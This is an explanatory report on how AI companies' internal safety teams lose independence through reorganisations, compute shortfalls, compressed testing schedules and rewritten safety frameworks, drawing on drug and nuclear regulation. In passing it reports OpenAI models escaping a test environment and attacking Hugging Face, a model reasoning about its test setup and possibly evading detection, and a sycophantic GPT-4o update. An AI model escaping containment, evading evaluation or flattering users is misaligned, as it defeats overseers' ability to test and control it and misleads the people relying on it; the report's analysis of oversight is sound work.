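# How internal safety teams lose independence from product teams, and how to prevent it

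## What independence means for an internal safety function

The safety function of an artificial intelligence company consists of the employees who test new models for dangerous behaviour, judge how serious the risks are, and advise on or decide whether to release a model to the public. They have to check the work on which their employer's income depends. Banks, drug manufacturers and nuclear plant operators have had comparable units for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

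Suppose a model is due to launch on Thursday. On Tuesday a tester reports that, in three of twelve attempts, the model helped a pretend attacker break into a simulated hospital network. The researchers who trained the model think the prompts were contrived and expect a filter to catch most of them. The sales staff have promised customers the launch date, and someone now has to decide whether to keep it.

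The tester belongs to the safety function. The researchers and the sales staff are both on the product team, meaning the people whom the company judges by whether a product ships, sells or improves. A ruling that the launch must wait until the filter passes a new test is a hold, and a more senior person's decision to launch on Thursday anyway is an override. The safety function is independent if it can reach a judgement about the result, and act on it, without the consent of those who gain from the launch. An independent tester may still be wrong, since three attempts out of twelve is thin evidence, and an executive who overrides a weak finding may be doing the job properly.

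### Where the safety function sits

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, which banking supervisors promoted after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company might adopt it. The first line builds the product and manages its risks, and includes the model developers, the product managers and the executives above them. The second line, usually risk management and compliance staff, advises the developers and also monitors and challenges how they handle risk. The third line is internal audit, a permanent unit that examines both the developers and the risk staff. It reports to the board of directors, which oversees management and can replace the chief executive.

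Internal audit would take no part in Tuesday's decision. Six months later, it might ask how many holds the company had imposed that year and what happened to them.

Safety evaluators fit the three lines model badly. Checking developers' work resembles a second-line job, but Schuett advised against giving second-line duties to technical safety teams because they rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. Schuett was describing companies in 2022, but a difficulty remains wherever the same people train safe behaviour into a model and test whether the training worked, because they are checking their own first-line work. The second line's role is also limited to support and challenge, and Schuett counted a legal team as second line only if it had no power of decision. A safety team that can stop a launch therefore has more authority than the second-line role allows, and a company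 can adopt the whole model without settling whether anyone may stop a launch.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that second-line staff are too close to the people pursuing profit, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Boards have a similar problem because non-executive directors work part-time and rely heavily on what executives tell them. This is the main reason for giving them their own audit unit, although Schuett (2023) warned in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that senior management can capture that unit too.

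### Four senses of "independent"

People who call a safety team independent may mean any of four things. Independence may depend on whom the head of the team reports to, and whether that person is also responsible for the launch. It may depend on who sets the team's budget and headcount and decides its members' bonuses and promotions. It may depend on whether the team can run its own tests and read the raw results, or has to rely on the product team's account of them. Or it may depend on whether the team can impose a hold that stands until the team lifts it, or can only advise the chief executive.

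A team can easily have one of these and lack the rest. For example, a head of safety might report directly to the chief executive and take no orders from the product side, so the organisation chart shows an independent team. But the head of research approves her hiring and has a say in her bonus. The test logs sit on the developers' servers, and she receives only a two-page summary that the developers wrote. Company policy requires the chief executive to consider her view, but not to follow it.

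Giving her a veto would not obviously help, because she would still have only the summary to go on.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what the organisation decides. In this account, real authority depends on who has the information.

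Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. The projects look alike from the outside, and at least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. By putting in effort, the superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. The superior holds the formal right to decide. If she has learned the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best. If she has not but the subordinate has, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because their interests overlap enough for his proposal to beat doing nothing. If neither of them knows anything, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore makes the effective choice with probability

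(1 − E) × e

although he has no right to decide at all. Take E = 0.3 and e = 0.9, figures chosen only for illustration. The subordinate then determines the outcome in 63% of cases, the superior decides on her own knowledge in 30%, and nothing happens in the remaining 7%.

The model also gives a reason why the superior may stop looking. Write B for what she gains from her own favourite, and α for the share of B that she can expect from his. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she expects

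E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

so each addition to E is worth (1 − eα) × B per unit. That value shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (a higher e) or as his interests come closer to hers (a higher α). She checks less, and his real authority grows. Nobody has to behave badly for this to happen.

The head of safety corresponds to the superior in Aghion and Tirole's analysis, and the developers to the subordinate. She can veto the developers' proposals, but they hold the logs, so unless she can find out for herself what the model did, she will mostly approve them. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and a reviewer with six launches in a month and two days for the current one faces both.

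The same mechanism can also help the safety function. A chief executive who has the final say but no time to study test results will tend to follow the evaluators who have studied them, even if they can only advise. She will do so only while she trusts them and hears no competing account, which the developers are well placed to offer.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior can always choose to do nothing. When the decision is whether to release a product, the effect of doing nothing depends on the company's rule. If the product ships unless the reviewer objects, an uninformed reviewer lets it through by doing nothing. If it can't ship without her signature, she can refuse to sign until she has seen the evidence, which gives the developers a reason to show it to her.

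### The drug rule and the nuclear rule

US law has dealt with internal checking units in two industries, and it protects them in nearly opposite ways.

Drug manufacturers work under current good manufacturing practice, or CGMP, the binding US rules for making drugs. The central provision on internal checking is *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in Title 21 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It gives a unit inside the company, which the industry generally calls the quality unit, the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" components, containers, labelling, in-process materials and finished drugs, including drugs that another firm makes under contract. The unit can also approve or reject any procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, and can review production records to check that they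 contain no errors or that any errors have been fully investigated. It must have access to adequate laboratory facilities, and its responsibilities must be in writing.

The section does not use the word "independent" and has no provisions on the unit's reporting line, budget, pay or appointments. Its wording would allow a manufacturer to place the head of quality under the head of production.

Guidance fills part of this gap for makers of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, wrote a guide for these makers, ICH Q7, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes as non-binding advice. FDA's *Q7 Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* (2016) recommends a quality unit "that is independent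 of production" and lists releasing or rejecting the ingredients among the duties that the unit should not delegate. It also recommends that nobody release or use materials before the unit has finished evaluating them, unless a suitable system, such as quarantine, allows for it.

FDA's *Q7 Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* (2018), a later set of questions and answers about the guide, explains that independence is meant to prevent conflicts of interest. Whoever makes the final decision on, for example, releasing a batch should have no responsibility for production. This requires little more than a separation of duties. A head of quality who has no production duties but reports to the person running the factory meets the letter of the guidance, though arguably not its aim. The answers also leave open who performs the tests, provided that the quality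 unit oversees the testing and the results. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, this is a weakness, because the people who run the tests know most about them.

Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, which dates from 1970, sets quality assurance criteria for nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants. Criterion I, in the eCFR text, requires quality assurance staff to report to a level of management that secures their authority and organisational freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Companies may choose their own structure, since staff numbers, activities and sites vary, but those responsible for quality assurance at a site must have direct access to the managers they need. The criterion gives them the power to identify quality problems, to initiate, recommend or provide solutions, and to verify that the solutions have been implemented,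 but it does not list a power to reject.

Criterion X, later in CustomsMobile's copy of *Appendix B to Part 50*, describes something like a hold. A project may have mandatory inspection points, and work cannot proceed past them without the consent of the plant applicant's designated representative. But the criterion applies only to projects that require such points, and it does not reserve the consent for quality assurance staff.

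Plant operators may eventually have an alternative to Appendix B. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a new quality assurance framework that licensees could opt into, which it described as more flexible and closer to international practice (NRC, 2026). Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes performance-based criteria, with requirements graded for different parts of a plant. The proposal was still not final in late October, when Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the first major reactor rule completed under the same executive order was a different one, on the use of government test data.

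Applied to the Thursday launch, the drug rule would let the safety function refuse the release, but the head of product could still supervise the people who refuse it. The nuclear rule would give the safety function direct access to executives and a position where the launch date should not influence it, but the function could only make recommendations. Each rule supplies what the other lacks, though neither does much about bonuses and promotions. The drug rule is more concrete about evidence, since it provides for laboratories and a right to review production records.

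Drug manufacturing is, within limits, a useful comparison for AI companies because drug manufacturers have an internal unit with the legal power to stop a release. Decades of public enforcement by the FDA also show how that power has failed.

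## How reorganisations, resources and careers weaken safety teams at AI companies

An AI company can close a safety team with a memo to staff, but a drug manufacturer cannot close its quality unit that way. OpenAI has closed or merged several safety teams since 2024. Closures make the news, but a team can also lose its independence while keeping its name and most of its people. This happens when the company puts the team under an executive judged on model progress, denies it computing power, staff or access, or lets its members see that disagreement is bad for a career. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, because reporters have covered its internal disputes far more closely than any competitor's.

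### The 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher. The company promised that, over the next four years, this work would get "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and every team in an AI company wants more of it.

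OpenAI disbanded Superalignment ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20%. Leaders set each team's computing allowance every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between allocations. According to Kahn's sources, leaders routinely refused Superalignment's flex requests, even though the team was using far less than OpenAI had promised. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew reported that a later magazine investigation put the team's real share at 1–2%.

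The wording would have made the promise hard to enforce anyway. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have left as much as 17% until the fourth year, but it closed the team in the first. The promise also covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had since tripled its capacity, even the most generous reading would have given the team less than 7% of the new total.

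A safety team can be weakened without anyone intending it. Chips given to a product team produce something executives can measure by the next quarter, such as a faster model or more subscribers, while safety researchers may take two years to produce a result, or may find a reason to delay a launch. If leaders compare the two teams' requests afresh every quarter, the product team will usually win, and each decision will look sensible on its own. The safety researchers then plan smaller experiments and get weaker findings, which makes their next request easier to refuse. Superalignment did publish a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

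A team in this position needs someone who can argue for it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get it chips. Five said that the shortage got worse from then on, while one disagreed, saying that the shortage had existed from the start.

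OpenAI's leaders also turned down requests from people who did not work on safety. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reported in early 2026, citing people close to senior researcher Jerry Tworek, that the leaders refused his appeals for computing power and staff. Teams working on image and video generation felt neglected too. OpenAI may therefore have refused Superalignment's requests because it put ChatGPT ahead of everything else, rather than because it singled out safety, though the team would have been just as short of chips either way.

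Staff would probably notice a series of small requests being refused between budget rounds long before the company withdrew the headline figure. For people who test models before release, the equivalent may be a request for raw logs that goes unanswered.

### Moving safety under research

Suppose the head of safety and the head of research both report to the chief executive, who hears from both when they disagree about a launch. The company then moves the safety team under the head of research. The rules for holding a launch and the testers' jobs stay the same. But the head of research can now settle the disagreement himself, and the chief executive may hear only that there was an issue and that staff have dealt with it. Insiders would notice this change first. The head of research also writes the head of safety's performance review, divides the budget between training and testing, and has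 a large say in who succeeds her. If the company judges him on how fast its models improve, pressure to ship can affect all of these decisions.

Most of OpenAI's changes since 2024 have gone in this direction. After Sutskever and Leike resigned that May, the company told the roughly 25 people left in Superalignment that it was reassigning them. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked him and replied that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model".

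In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up its Preparedness team, to another job in the research organisation (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). Preparedness tested models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. In October Miles Brundage resigned as senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single AI system as capable as a person. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and absorbed it into other departments. Brundage wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI.

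In April 2025, Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, reported that Mądry's successor as head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down to work on healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the company had brought all its safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own staff. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group, decided which safeguards a model needed.

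OpenAI next disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

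In July 2026 the company merged the management of safety and research. Zeff reported in WIRED that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. Achiam announced his departure the same week, and Agarwal also left that month.

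The three closures at OpenAI affected release decisions less than their number implies, because none of those teams checked the next model. Superalignment studied how to control systems that did not yet exist, AGI Readiness gave advice, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's purpose. Losing them may have made OpenAI less thoughtful about the long term, but Heidecke's staff did the checking. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work included the preparedness evaluations for dangerous capabilities. The July merger therefore matters more for the independence of the safety function than the three earlier closures, although every team involved survived it.

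### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of its initial public offering.

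OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for the site's earlier version of the story. It said Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness, which Engadget understood to be the only change. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August.

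In both accounts, the work continues and a different senior person leads each subject. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. If Engadget is right about Scandinaro, there may be nobody below Jain who works only on catastrophic risk.

The name matters less than the reporting line above it. Under the July arrangement Jain reports to Glaese, so on either account an assessment of catastrophic risk passes through an executive who also runs research. The public argument did not settle whether any of the subject leaders can hold a release, or who would put their results together. A model that is somewhat better at both hacking and improving itself could pass a separate review of each, even though someone who looked at both results might want to stop it.

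### The case for integration

OpenAI has a serious argument for the merger. Chen told staff that the company was training models much faster, which had greatly shortened release cycles and created "bigger coordination challenges" around safety than ever before. He told WIRED that safety work needed to be part of developing the most advanced models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

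A separate team that receives the finished model on Monday and finds the problem on Tuesday can recommend a filter or a delay to the Thursday launch. The filter leaves the underlying behaviour in place, and a delay this late is expensive. A tester who worked beside the developers could have run the same test on an unfinished version two months earlier, before anyone had promised customers a date. She could have asked the developers to remove some of the training examples or change what the training rewarded. She would also know which training runs had gone strangely and where to find the logs.

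A safety researcher who works within a development team may have more real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, than a colleague elsewhere who has a veto but only a two-page summary to go on, because she is better informed. She can also make the model safer, which an inspector can't. If most safety problems are much easier to fix early than late, a company that keeps its safety staff out of development will end up with more dangerous models and more arguments about them.

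Separating a safety team can also damage its relations with developers. Two weeks after Superalignment's leaders quit in 2024, The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought it might have been a mistake from the start to separate the team from the rest of research, partly because this can create an us-versus-them dynamic. A team that developers regard as outsiders will hear about problems late, if at all. Altman and Brockman made a related point in their reply to Leike, calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and for harmony between safety and capabilities.

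This is a strong case for putting safety staff inside development, but a much weaker one for having the head of research manage the people who judge the finished model. A company could place testers among the developers and still leave the final judgement to someone outside research. A tester who helped to fix the model during development has a stake in finding that the fix worked. Shorter release cycles make coordination harder, as Chen says, but they also give whoever runs research more to lose by delaying a release. The Information questioned the 2024 reorganisation, which appeared to concentrate more power directly under Altman.

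### The price of objecting

A company can discourage dissent without dismissing anyone. Suppose a tester argues for delaying a launch and wins, and the launch slips by three weeks. Six months later, her manager gives a project she wanted to someone else. There is an ordinary reason for the decision, but her colleagues can't tell whether it is the real one. They know only that she objected and then did less well. The next colleague to find a problem writes "some concerns remain" instead of "not ready", and another mentions a result over lunch but never puts it in writing. An executive who later reviews the files finds few objections and concludes that the launches are going well. Softer wording is therefore the early sign that dissent is being discouraged, and colleagues are better placed to notice it than anyone who reads only the final reports.

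Employees of AI companies often hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, so they have more to lose by falling out with it, especially when an IPO is approaching. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares or both. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former employees who criticised the company could lose their shares. Altman said that he had not known about this term and that the company had never enforced it.

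The public evidence that OpenAI's safety staff suffered in this way is suggestive at best. Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Two people familiar with the exit of Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left after suggesting that the company was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry's reassignment was particularly alarming because he had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". But Mądry went to work on AI reasoning, an important area at OpenAI. None of these accounts shows the company punishing a named person for a particular safety finding. If the mechanism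 works as described, though, such cases would rarely come to light, because each event would have an ordinary explanation.

### Does it happen elsewhere?

In *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Platformer described a cycle it had seen at Meta and Google before OpenAI. A company gives a team of idealists priority for a while, then executives lose interest, commercial incentives take over and the team's funding runs out. Some team members go public. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. This closely matches what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, but the columnist was generalising from teams that had ended badly, and teams that kept their budgets would not have prompted a column.

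Meta has since weakened human review in a different way. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Until then, human reviewers had to approve a change before it was released. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The product team itself would then confirm that it had met those requirements. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues". But according to NPR, the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

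Under the old rule, a feature waited for a human reviewer, but under Meta's plan most features would go ahead without any reviewer seeing them. The change did not require Meta to close a team or overrule a reviewer. Skipping human review may well be sensible for thousands of trivial changes, and it could leave experts more time for the hard cases. The danger is that the system relies on the product team's questionnaire answers to decide which changes are trivial. Because these were reviews of social media features, the plan is weak evidence about how Meta treats the people who test its most advanced models.

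Anthropic is a harder test because its founders were safety staff who left OpenAI in an earlier wave of departures. On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, published his resignation letter to colleagues. His most widely quoted line was the warning that "the world is in peril", which CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) reported alongside similar departures from several companies. More relevant to independence is his statement that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

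He did not say why he was leaving, and the sentence could describe many workplaces. It could refer to a safety finding that managers set aside, or to the general difficulty of living up to high standards under pressure. It is some evidence that even a company with unusually safety-minded founders faces that pressure, but it doesn't show that anyone overrode Anthropic's safety staff.

### Leavers and the people who stay

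The public record on safety teams consists mostly of resignations and reorganisations, which are weak evidence of how much authority a team has. Outsiders can seldom see whether a team's advice still changes anything, and even insiders may struggle to tell. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised", whether the company had done it, or who was working on it.

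Departures from safety teams are also hard to interpret without a comparison. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August of that year, but the significance of that figure depends on how many other researchers left over the same period. When several safety and ethics leaders left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the changes mainly to strategy, and quoted a source who called them a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. AI researchers also change jobs often. Two of Google's best-known researchers left for rivals in a single month, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and some of Meta's expensive recruits quit soon after arriving.

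Safety staff who leave and speak publicly are not a random sample. People who lost an argument have more reason to leave and to describe the company harshly. But people who signed restrictive agreements or are waiting for their shares may keep quiet about worse things. It isn't obvious which bias is larger.

Testimony from current employees helps a little here, since it at least doesn't come from people who left with grievances. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. But employees may fear a model whether or not their managers listen to them, so the report is better evidence of the danger they see than of their authority.

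Some researchers have a good deal of informal authority. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported for Axios in October 2026 that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their companies. The newsletter version of her story, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), described a small group who challenged executives, shaped policy and complicated the companies' negotiations with the US government. Any deal the companies made with the government or with one another would also have to satisfy their top scientists. These researchers have such influence because they are scarce. Competition for talent had pushed the pay of the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), and some also had favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom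 to speak in public.

Seven current OpenAI employees have used that freedom to give more than $215,000 to a political group that supports tighter safety rules, according to a July report, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). The group exists partly to counter a far richer network that Brockman backs. By October, Brockman had dropped plans to spend a further $25 million, which Axios cited as a sign that researchers were influencing the company's political strategy. This suggests that dissent does not always end a career at OpenAI.

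However, this leverage belongs mostly to individuals whom a company cannot easily replace, usually those who can build better models. An evaluator whose job the company could fill in a month has much less. Researchers can also use their leverage to seek higher pay or to support causes unrelated to caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used their collective leverage to bring back the chief executive whom the board had dismissed. A threat to resign also stops working once the researcher leaves. Sutskever was among the most prominent AI scientists in the world, and after he left OpenAI, Superalignment had nobody else who could get it chips.

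## How deadlines, product metrics and rewritten rules decide a release

A safety team can keep its leader, staff and chips and still have little say in what the company releases. The launch date may leave it too little time to find a problem. It may find one but lose the argument because a chart shows that users like the new model. Executives may loosen a written standard the team relies on just as a model is about to fail it. None of these cases requires anyone to overrule the team, so the company's records may show no override.

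### Testing time and the launch date

Safety testing comes near the end of a project, so delays in earlier work reduce the time left for it. Suppose a company plans four weeks of testing before a launch on 30 June. Training overruns by ten days, and a fault in the first version takes another three to fix. If the launch date stands, the testers have just over two weeks left, although nobody decided to halve the testing. They can ask for a delay, but they have to ask before they have found anything wrong, and unfinished testing is a weaker argument for delay than a failed test.

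The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, had longer with GPT-4o. They worked on successive versions from early March until late June, about six weeks after the launch, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled it from company disclosures using an AI model and spot-checked the results. Both accounts can be true, since the newspaper was describing the company's own tests for catastrophic risks.

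In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that testers sometimes had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one current tester said.

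OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy it updated a few days later, says that advances in reasoning had let the company improve models with less training, so it was releasing them more often and needed tests that could keep up. Every model covered by the policy would go through automated "scalable evaluations", which indicate whether it may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The Safety Advisory Group could then ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

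Some arithmetic helps in judging this reply. If a failure occurs with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester who does 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 runs, her chance is 63%. If she only has time for 300, it is 26%, so she will probably report that she found nothing. If customers then use the model a million times a day in similar ways, they will encounter the failure about a thousand times daily.

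Automation helps, because a computer may be able to do 3,000 short runs overnight. But something also has to recognise a failure when it happens. If an automated grader catches only half of the failures, the chance of finding one in 3,000 runs falls from 95% to 78%. The runs also have to resemble how people will use the model, and repeating thirty prompts a hundred times each reveals little about situations that those prompts don't cover. Writing better prompts, repairing broken tests and reading strange transcripts can take skilled people days, and a short deadline leaves them less time for this work.

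The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It calls for evaluation teams to have time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It also expects companies to give outside evaluators adequate time.

The test periods disclosed in 2026 were much shorter. According to miclchen's compilation, SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, assessed versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days and its US counterpart had one week. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, received a first version on 24 January but declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would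 have taken significant time to develop. The longest documented period for a recent model was for GPT-5 in August 2025, when the evaluator METR received access four weeks before release and worked for three weeks.

These figures cover only outside testers whose dates a company or evaluator published. A company's own staff may start much earlier, though often on a version that differs from the one customers get. Apollo's refusal did not stop the release, but it is a useful precedent for internal teams because a tester who runs out of time can decline to give a verdict instead of reporting that she found no problem.

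More time before launch would not solve everything. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and saw the model reasoning about the test environment. METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less in tests, they might only have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional test before release could not settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems. In the formula, p may be lower in testing than in use, and extra runs will not correct for that.

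### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published the following week, describes in unusual detail how the company let a product metric outweigh the judgement of its experts.

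During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

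OpenAI then ran automated tests of the update's ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. So did the results of the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process.

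Internal experts also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the experts explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good results in other tests. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The post-mortem attributes the decision to "we" and names no executive or committee, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone on the safety side had a say.

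The A/B test was a poor way to settle the disagreement because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the test. The experts were drawing on different evidence, so their unease deserved more weight than such a vague concern would normally get.

OpenAI did have some case for launching. The testers were experienced model designers, closer to the product team than to an independent safety team, and "slightly off" is a weak reason to stop a release. A company that delayed every update over such a comment would release very little. But OpenAI could have held this one for two days while the testers collected examples of what bothered them. Instead, it treated the launch as the default, and the people with doubts had to make the case against it.

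The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal data showed that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could undo the mistake because it still controlled the model. If it had published the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, other people could have kept using the faulty version.

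OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to have volunteers try some models before general release and to announce even subtle updates.

These changes made expert judgement a formal part of the decision, but they did not specify who could block a launch based on it. If the person weighing the evidence is responsible for user growth, they may let good metrics override the next vague warning.

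### When companies rewrite the standard

A written standard gives a safety team something to cite besides its own opinion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Both companies call their policy a living document, and they have good reason to revise it as they learn more.

A looser rule can produce better testing. Anthropic originally required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model, but in October 2024 it changed this to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods.

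OpenAI's revision of April 2025 is harder to judge. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release a model with more than a "medium" risk. The new text allowed it to release a model with "High" capability, such as the ability to help a novice create a known biological threat, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit already applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved it to other policies.

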